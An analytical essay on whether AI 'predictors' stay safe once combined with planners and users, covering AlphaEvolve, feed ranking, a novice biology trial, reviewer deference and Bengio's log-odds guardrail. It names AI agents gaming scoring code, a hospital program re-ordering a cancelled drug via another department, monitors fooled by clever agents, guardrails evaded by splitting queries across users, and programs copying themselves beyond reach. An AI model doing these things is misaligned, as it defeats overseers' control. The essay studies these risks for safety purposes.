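Agents require different safeguards from other hazards because they look for ways around obstacles. A lid keeps rain out of a dustbin, but a raccoon will work on the lid until it finds a way in. If the combination of a predictor and its user is an agent, its owners should expect it to get around obstacles, including deliberate safeguards. The predictor itself will not resist being switched off, but the combination may still be hard to stop if the program around the predictor can send its questions to another one, or if the person using it doesn't want anybody to interfere.

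A system can pass the causal test without being something that anyone can hold responsible. Suppose the hospital's ordering program picks the cheapest drug and a patient dies, although the predictor had honestly reported that the drug would probably fail. The manager who chose the goal and the programmer who connected the program to the pharmacy both made decisions that led to the death. A nurse who had two seconds to approve each order had much less choice. Calling the whole arrangement "an AI agent" could hide these differences. Bengio and colleagues call for security measures and regulation against misuse, as well as technical guardrails.

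The word "agent" matters most for testing. Researchers could give a predictor several hundred patient records and ask twice for the chance of a cure with each drug. One version would mention that the reader orders the drug with the higher figure, and the other that the reader orders the one with the lower figure. If drug A leads in the first version and trails in the second, the predictor is probably steering the reader towards drug A. Small differences would be harder to interpret, since a doctor who deliberately picks worse drugs may also give worse care, and an honest predictor's figures would reflect that. The coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly checked whether forecasts leaned towards an outcome the model preferred.

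A predictor could pass this test and still be part of a dangerous combination, so the combination needs its own test. In a simulated ward, researchers could have a nurse cancel a drug order and then watch what the program does next. It might accept the cancellation, ask for a reason, or order the same drug through another department. They would have to repeat the test whenever someone changed the goal or gave the program access to another system, even if the predictor stayed the same.

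## How powerful have combinations with predictors proved to be?

Nobody has built a predictor far better than any human expert, so nobody can measure what a person could do with one. Researchers have measured weaker combinations, with results ranging from a quantum program that needs about 1/290 of the resources of the previous best to a laboratory trial that found no significant effect.

Cases where developers trained the model only for accuracy directly test the argument about predictors. If developers also used reinforcement learning, part of the model's success may come from habits, such as checking and retrying, that training for accuracy alone might not have produced.

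### A toxicity predictor in reverse

Programs that design drugs often have one part that proposes molecules and another that predicts their properties. A formula then lowers the score of any molecule with high predicted toxicity. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and his colleagues changed such a formula so that predicted toxicity raised the score instead, and the program generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, these included known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Urbina's group made none of the molecules, and published the result as a warning without the operational details.

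Somebody with a different aim turned a safety tool into a weapons search by rewriting the scoring. This is the same change as replacing "highest" with "lowest" in the hospital's ordering program. The part that forecasts toxicity is a predictor in the strict sense, and its forecasts stayed the same. The part that proposes molecules belongs to the planner because it follows the score.

The number of candidates doesn't measure how much harm the search could have done. A search for the highest predicted toxicity also collects molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates, like the "false treasures" that Bengio's group worries about. The known weapons on the list suggest that the predictions had some basis, but nobody has tested the new molecules. Making one would also take materials, equipment and skill that a prediction doesn't supply. The review concludes only that such a system is easy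 to redirect, which seems right.

### FunSearch: a predictor with an automatic scorer

In the toxicity case the score was itself a forecast, but Google DeepMind's 2023 system FunSearch works on problems where ordinary code can measure how good an answer is. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe its best-known test, the cap set problem, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The problem uses a grid of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

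FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a large cap set:

1. A person writes the scoring code and a simple starting program.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and adds the first line of a version 2.
3. A language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The scoring code runs the new program and discards it if it crashes or gives an invalid answer.
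5. Otherwise the program joins the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

The prompt in step 2 is an example of conditioning. It is a document in which each version is better than the one before, so a good continuation is a still better version, even if no one asks for an improvement.

The model was Codey, which Google had pretrained and then trained further on a large body of code. The researchers froze it, so it got no training on their problems. Among the discovery systems, this is about the closest to a pure predictor. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also found that the choice of model made little difference, as long as its training included enough code.

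FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. It took on the order of a million samples from its language model, and only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, about 24 runs would give an even chance of at least one success. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Most of FunSearch's power came from generating a huge number of programs and reliably discarding the bad ones.

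A related result shows the size of the advance more clearly. A single number describes how fast the largest possible cap sets grow as dimensions are added, and mathematicians had shown that it lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower limit to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap. The researchers also contributed a good deal. FunSearch's first attempt reached 2.2184. They then noticed a symmetry in the program it had written and told it to search only for symmetric solutions. About four fifths of the improvement came after that.

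The gains were larger on a practical problem, packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. With 100,000 simulated items, a standard rule used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. On a standard set of smaller problems, the excess fell only from 5.81% to 5.30%.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a larger system built around the same loop. The differences are considerable:

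| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Can be hours, on many machines |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Better results |
| How developers trained the model | Prediction of text and code | Prediction, then reinforcement learning |

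AlphaEvolve uses commercial Gemini models, so its results are weaker evidence about pure predictors. AlphaEvolve needs about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, which could be due to its models' reinforcement learning, their larger size or more informative prompts. No published experiment separates these causes.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 needed. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and another of its improvements cut the training time of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve itself runs on, by 1%.

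Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran a wider test of AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems and published its failures along with its successes (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. On one simple problem, beating the published record cost only a few dollars in model fees.

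The search also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some scoring programs checked a condition, such as a function never being negative, only at sample points, and the search found candidates that met the condition at those points but broke it between them. This is the same problem as the jeweller's taped photograph, but it happened in real experiments. Georgiev and colleagues had to design their scoring code carefully to prevent it.

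Subject experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. On one problem, the search stalled until the researchers told the system how good a solution could be. It then immediately found much better solutions and eventually matched the known result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that setting up a problem usually takes no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how specialists work with the system, describes experts who spent many months finding the goals and constraints that led it to valid solutions. So automatic scoring may be easy to run but still take a lot of expert work to get right.

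AlphaEvolve seems to be best at combining standard ideas that nobody has had time to try together. Georgiev and colleagues thought in 2025 that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and later work on matrix multiplication fits this view. The work needed to multiply two large n×n grids of numbers grows roughly as n<sup>ω</sup>, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best known limit on ω. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177 by optimising an existing method, using AlphaEvolve to refine the final optimiser (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). OpenAI soon proved a limit of 2.25 from a different starting point, an improvement roughly 750 times as large (*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, 2026).

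By May 2026 people were using AlphaEvolve well beyond mathematics. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's review of the system's first year, lists a 30% cut in one kind of DNA sequencing error and a power-grid model that now finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Google offers the system to all its cloud customers, who supply their own starting program and goal.

### Proofs in place of tests

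The latest work in this line, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, November 2026), deals with programs that nobody can test by running them. Large quantum computers don't exist yet, and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs, so a proof replaces the test. A researcher uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to specify what the program must do. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then write the program, state the computing resources it needs, and prove that both are right. The agents post results and dead ends on a shared wiki and criticise one another's ideas at scheduled conferences.

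The agents can edit their own files, so they could also appear to succeed by weakening the statement they are supposed to prove. To prevent this, a separate program compares every submission with a fixed copy of the original statement.

The agents reduced the resources needed, measured as the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of times a particularly resource-intensive operation is used. They did so by a factor of 12 for a simulation of fusion fuel, 8 for one in photochemistry and 2.5 for one of an enzyme that breaks down drugs. For the arcsine function, a common arithmetic step, the reduction was more than 290-fold.

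The agents reached the arcsine result in two stages. In the first, they used only a restricted kind of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, and they cut the resources the circuit needed by a factor of about 260. In the second, they lifted the restriction and relied on proofs, which cut those resources by another 11%. Nearly all of the gain came while checking was fastest, but the second stage started from a circuit that the agents had already improved a great deal, so there may have been little left to find.

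These agents are very different from pure predictors. They show what a generator and a reliable checker can do together, but not how much the pair could still do if the generator had learned only to predict.

### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media feeds are the combinations that most people encounter every day. For each post, a network predicts how likely a particular user is to like it, reply to it or share it. A formula combines these probabilities into a score, and the feed puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

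Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and an angry political post has chances of 4% and 5%. If a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10, the photo scores 0.20 and the political post 0.54. If each counts for 1 point, the photo scores higher, 0.11 to 0.09. The forecasts are the same, so whoever sets the weights decides which post people see.

The network that forecasts reactions is a predictor, but a commercial feed isn't a clean test of one. The network learns from reactions to posts that earlier versions promoted, so its scores can be partly self-fulfilling. Companies can also keep whichever version makes people use the platform more, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

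*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those whom the researchers switched to the algorithm differed from those who stayed in several ways:

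| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 standard deviations |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 standard deviations |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | 41%, compared with 33% |
| Party allegiance and hostility to the other party | No significant effect |

Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect on their views. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these activists after the algorithm was switched off, which likely explains the difference.

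These shifts are small for one person, and the margins of error are wide. The gap over Ukraine's president, 7.4 points before rounding, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. But a five-point shift among ten million users would amount to half a million people. The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended these shifts. A combination that ranks posts for engagement can apparently change political opinion as a side effect, and switching it off doesn't necessarily change opinion back.

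The experiment compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't show which part was responsible. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) isolated two features in a controlled experiment and found that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together pushed audiences apart and towards more extreme material. In a field experiment with 9,386 users, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems against the platforms' own. Polarization, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there changed significantly, but the other seven main outcomes did not. The people who choose the ranking rule therefore have some influence over its social effects, though this influence seems limited.

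### People who take advice from an AI system

In all the cases so far, software picks the best candidates, and the results look quite different when people do the picking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools more than 100 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. Pairs outperformed the stronger partner when that partner was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

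A person working with a program can do better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 70. The doctor overrules the program in 20 cases, rejecting a correct answer in 15 of them and correcting a mistake in the other 5. Together they get 90 − 15 + 5 = 80 cases right.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older, non-generative ones, which typically output a classification or a probability, so the results are fairly direct evidence about predictors. For an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the much smaller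 set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The models behind today's chatbots have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the newer figures bear less directly on pure predictors.

For a user with harmful aims, the 0.53 is more relevant than the shortfall. Such a person cares whether the system makes them more capable than they were before, and it matters little to them that the system might have done even better alone. The shortfall does suggest that a program that simply follows the forecasts would often beat a person who second-guesses them, which gives people a reason to leave the decisions to the program.

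Results also vary enormously between tasks, which the averages don't show. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this is only a correlation. The true shortfall may be a bit smaller than measured, because choosing the better of two partners after seeing both scores slightly favours the one that got lucky.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of hands-on tasks that model how a scientist would produce a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions.

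Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. On the simplest core task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded, a difference just short of significance. But people with AI tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

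The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect of those models on people like these is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

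The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped.

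None of these models was a pure predictor, and all of them are now more than a year old.

### Does cheap scoring explain the difference?

| Combination | Pure predictor? | What checks the results | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed toxicity score | Yes, for the toxicity forecasts | More forecasts | Tens of thousands of candidates, none made |
| FunSearch | Nearly | Code that runs each program | New records, some by small margins |
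| AlphaEvolve | No | Code that runs each program | Better solutions to 20% of over 50 open problems |
| Gemini 4 agents | No | Computer-checked proofs | Costs 2.5 to 290 times lower |
| X's feed | Partly | Users' reactions | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| People with older AI | Often | A person's judgement | 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner |
| Novices with AI | No | Physical experiments | No significant difference |

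The gains seem to be large where software can score results quickly, and uncertain where a person has to judge or carry out each step. The time each attempt takes may explain the difference. If one attempt in 10,000 is good, a computer that scores an attempt in a second can go through 10,000 in under three hours, but the same search would take about 192 years if each attempt required a week of laboratory work. Meta's robot arm avoided this delay because its software searched a video predictor's forecasts, and the arm physically made only the chosen movement.

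The evidence mostly supports this, but "large" overstates the gains in several of the automatic cases. FunSearch closed 0.4% of a gap, and AlphaEvolve helped to lower the limit on ω by less than 0.0002. Gains seem to be reliable when results are easy to score, because the program can keep its rare successes and discard everything else. Their size depends on how much room for improvement people had left. Feeds also have plenty of automatic feedback, yet their measured effect on engagement was small.

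The comparison is also far from a fair experiment. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve were among the best in the world, while Hong's participants were beginners. The models, dates and measures of success also differed. No study has kept the same model, task and users and changed only how much effort scoring takes. The two stages of the arcsine search come closest, but their order makes the result harder to interpret.

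These measurements set no upper limit on how powerful combinations with far more capable predictors could be, partly because the range of things software can check keeps growing. FunSearch could handle only programs that it could run and score within minutes, and three years later agents were proving the correctness of programs that no existing computer can run.

Another reason, more important to the argument about prediction, is that a sufficiently accurate predictor could itself score candidates quickly. If it could reliably forecast whether a treatment would work, a hospital could check 10,000 treatments in an afternoon and try only the best one on a patient. Problems that now need slow experiments would become more like the cap set problem, where candidates can be scored quickly. The toxicity search already used forecasts as scores, but nobody had verified them, and the search's real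 power depended on their accuracy.

Someone would still have to carry out the chosen plan, and the novices' results suggest that this step can stop most beginners. It would be much less of an obstacle for a trained chemist or a program with access to an automated laboratory.

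## Can people keep control of such a combination?

A chemist who carries out a program's plan by hand can put down the flask at any point. If the program sends its instructions straight to an automated laboratory, stopping it takes somebody who notices the danger, can halt the equipment and is willing to do so. A combination is beyond human control in any of these situations:

- Nobody entitled to stop it can do so, for example because the planning program has copied itself to computers that its owners can't reach.
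- Nobody notices the need. A hospital's ordering program starts to harm patients, but the nurse who checks the orders approves them all.
- The people who notice would lose too much by stopping. The hospital's managers know about the harm, but they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work and would go bankrupt without the program.

A dictator who uses a predictor to find and arrest his opponents poses a different problem from loss of control, because he can switch the system off whenever he likes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control, because he now sees a technical way to avoid losing control. The two problems need different remedies, since a reliable off switch helps against a runaway program but makes the dictator's position more secure.

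### Do people catch wrong advice?

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action, but this works only if that person rejects the bad ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how well people do this on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

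In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

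People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were more confident than those who worked alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how often the advice misled people, since many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles where it was available, and people asked for it on 53% of those. Assuming it did no harm when people didn't ask, it made them miss a right answer in about 27% of the cases where they did, which is still a poor result for a safeguard.

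Relying on the chatbot was still reasonable. With these figures, people with a chatbot do better than people without one as long as it is right more than 36% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) notes that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. But the habit of deferring, though it usually helps, also means that people don't catch the bad advice.

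Shaw and Nave then found that people followed wrong advice about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle as without one (72% and 75%). In a third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. According to *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, which is still less than half.

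Another experiment from 2026 used an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions, to rule out sensible trust in a good tool as an explanation for deference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 27% without the model and 9% with it, and that the rate at which people admitted they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy with the model only to 16% and the rate of admitting they didn't know only to 8%.

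Other studies found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing a recommendation. One group switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 80%, which covers only people who chose to ask. But committing to an answer first may well protect people, because it gives them something to compare the advice with.

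Who the reviewers are also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies that found *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, had hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four found none.

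Small obstacles can make even a conscientious reviewer less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort. A nurse who can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it will probably approve too many orders.

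Suppose the hospital's program writes 10,000 orders a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the nurse behaves like the people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. She would stop 20 of the 100 wrong orders and override about 720 of the 9,900 right ones. A nurse who knows the patients would surely do better than someone solving puzzles, but a manager who saw figures like these would be tempted to remove the nurse rather than the program.

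### Handing over personal decisions

Those experiments lasted minutes, and the researchers chose the questions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) instead studied 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it make personal choices that should reflect their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale. In a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

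A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried this risk. The other two severe risks were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

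Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of them had repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent what they got. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

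Users rated conversations with at least a moderate risk more favorably than average. If people enjoy being led, neither they nor the company has an immediate reason to stop. The share of such conversations in user feedback also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

Claude isn't a pure predictor, and the false beliefs came mostly from flattery, which training on human approval encourages. A system trained only for accuracy should flatter people less. But it could still predict which romantic message would get a reply, and people could still send the messages it suggested without considering whether they meant them.

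### Why the reviewer may not last

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will stop using AI systems that only give advice, even if human approval makes them safer. The argument has four steps:

1. A human reviewer limits the speed of the whole process.
2. As the AI improves, the reviewer begins to introduce more mistakes than she removes.
3. Customers want results, not advice, so they pay more for a system that acts.
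4. A system that can act also learns better, so it becomes more intelligent than one that can't.

As a planning program gets faster, the pressure to remove the people who check its plans grows, even if their own work doesn't change. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to plan a treatment and a doctor takes one minute to approve it. Removing the doctor shortens the process from ten minutes to nine, which is hardly worth the risk. If a better program needs only six seconds, the doctor's minute is about 91% of the total, and removing her makes the process 11 times as fast. The danger is visible in stock trading, where firms that trade within fractions of a second can't have many people checking the trades. When a program goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone works out what is happening.

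Gwern's example of the second step is chess. In the 1990s, grandmasters who played with the help of a computer chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they let it choose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games between such pairs. Similarly, in the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, people who worked with an AI system that outperformed them did worse on average than the system alone.

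For the third step, Gwern points out that people who trade stocks over microseconds want the profit, not excellent advice about which stock to buy. The fourth step is that an AI system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses what data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run. Similarly, a medical trial that looks at its results along the way can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions and so match any tool.

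That proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out what it takes to make the agent safe. The fourth step also groups very different kinds of action together. Choosing the next training example gives a system no power over a hospital, so developers could get much of this benefit without letting it order drugs.

As of late 2026, the commercial part of the argument has held up well. The leading companies train their models to complete tasks, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to what users want and what makes business sense. The part about learning has held up less clearly, because the leading models still get much of their general knowledge from predicting recorded data. People are also still part of the work. Experts who used AlphaEvolve got much better results than other users because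 they knew which problems and goals to give it.

Commercial incentives alone are enough to threaten human control. To save the minute a doctor spends on approval, a hospital only has to delete the line of code that waits for it. The predictor doesn't have to be turned into an agent.

### Drift without anyone seeking power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry from single workplaces to whole societies. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI systems will outcompete people for more and more roles in the economy and in culture. People can steer institutions partly because institutions depend on them, so as that dependence shrinks, people become less able to keep institutions in line with human values.

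Suppose a city's hospital, newspaper and tax office each replace their staff with programs that choose actions from a predictor's forecasts. Each replacement saves money, and none of the programs tries to gain power. But the city no longer has tax inspectors who can refuse to carry out an unjust order, reporters who can resign in protest, or hospital staff who can close the hospital by striking. If the programs then gradually come to favour whatever is easiest to measure, such as shorter hospital stays, the residents will find it harder to resist, even if every predictor is honest and has no goals.

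Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. If such teams are more productive but express their members' values less faithfully, important work could already drift from those values while humans still do part of it.

One serious objection is that people also influence institutions in ways other than through their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own property and vote, and governments pay close attention to them. Cheap, honest forecasts should also make drift easier to notice. Voters could ask a predictor whether a proposed law would leave them with less say in ten years, and vote against it if the answer was yes. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why people with legal power and excellent advice would fail to use them.

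Competition is part of the answer. Suppose two rival hospitals each earn $10 million a year with human reviewers (the figures are invented). If only one drops its reviewers, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $4 million. If both do, accidents reduce their earnings to $8 million each. Each hospital earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than before. The managers can foresee this and still drop the reviewers. Within one country, voters could solve the problem by backing a law that makes both hospitals keep their reviewers. Voting helps less when the rivals are countries. The objection shows that drift isn't inevitable, but it relies on people being able to agree on common rules while they can still enforce them.

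### A predictor that checks its own answers

If human reviewers are slow and often too trusting, the predictor could do some of the checking, as in the guardrail planned for Scientist AI. Before releasing an answer, the program around the predictor has it estimate the probability of a harm that the designers have named, both if the answer goes out (p<sub>1</sub>) and if it doesn't (p<sub>0</sub>). The program then calculates how far the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub>, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold. Suppose a user asks how to grow a certain bacterium, and the harm is a local outbreak. The predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of an outbreak if the answer is withheld and 0.4% if it is released. The log-odds rise by about 1.39, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer.

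| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Result with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Released |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.39 | Withheld |
| 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 1.39 | Withheld |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | Released |

Because the rule compares odds, it can block a small increase in the chance of a rare harm and allow a much larger increase in the chance of a likely one. The answer in the second row adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of harm and is blocked, while the one in the last row adds ten and is allowed. This suits disasters that are normally very improbable. For harms that are already common, the designers would need a much lower threshold. For extremely rare harms, Bengio and colleagues set a floor and treat every probability below it as equal to the floor. If the floor were 0.001%, the answer in the third row would be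 allowed.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the threshold is a choice for society, since it depends on how much risk people will accept for each kind of harm. He also said he prefers this design to the monitors companies use now because a clever agent may find a small monitor easy to fool, while a large one is usually an agent too and might have goals of its own. He compared the large monitor to a prison guard who could be corrupted. An honest predictor about as capable as the agent would avoid both problems, if LawZero can build one.

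### What the guardrail can't stop

The guardrail is ordinary program code, so whoever owns the system can delete it or raise the threshold. Bengio acknowledged in the same interview that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". The predictor's honesty would not prevent this, because the predictor would still give accurate answers to the person who had removed the guardrail.

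The guardrail also can't prevent harms that the data don't reveal. A predictor that had only the medical records of 1890 would probably have predicted little harm from a plan to insulate schools with asbestos. An honest predictor gives a wider range of possibilities when evidence is thin, which makes the guardrail more cautious, but this helps only if something in the data suggests a possible harm.

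A third weakness is that answers that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. Suppose ten answers about the bacterium each raise the log-odds of an outbreak by 0.5. Each rise is below the threshold of 1, so the guardrail releases all ten answers. If the rises add, the total is 5, and the chance of an outbreak goes from 0.1% to about 13%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole system a risk budget and dividing it among the answers. With a total budget of 1 and 100 answers, each answer could raise the log-odds of harm by only 0.01, which increases the odds by about 1%. A limit that strict would block many useful answers. The program could instead keep a running total and become stricter as the budget runs out, but it would need a rule for when to reset the total. If it kept a separate total for each user, ten people could get around the budget by each asking one question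 and pooling the answers.

Withholding an answer sometimes does harm, although all of this assumes that it is the safe choice. For example, the town that lays sandbags only if it hears a flood forecast is left unprotected if a correct forecast is withheld.

### Can the predictor become a safe agent?

With a guardrail, companies still have a system that only answers questions, but their customers want one that acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent that keeps the same kind of guarantee. They would ask it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose an action.

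Here a planner searches a predictor's forecasts, so it could find the guardrail's mistakes. If one harmful plan in 1,000 gets past the guardrail, a planner that tries thousands of harmful plans will probably find one that does. Bengio accepts that no guardrail could withstand an opponent free to search for its errors.

Bengio's solution is for the same developers to control both the part that chooses actions and the part that forecasts harm. Both parts would be the same network answering different questions. The network would estimate how reliable each answer is and reject actions where its forecast of harm was too uncertain. Developers would train the action-choosing part so that it doesn't learn to favour those uncertain cases. Bengio says the resulting agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving what he calls a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that an untrained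 network could reach only by incredible luck.

This is plausible as a way to avoid the worst searches, but it has much weaker support than the predictor does, because the safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. The analogy between the two cases may also mislead, because the argument for the predictor depends on training that contains no signal leading towards harm, while an agent chooses its actions to reach a user's goal. A badly worded goal can lead straight to harm, as the jeweller's did when she asked only for a picture of her diamond, and the safety goal has to catch every such case. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

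### Would a safe design arrive in time?

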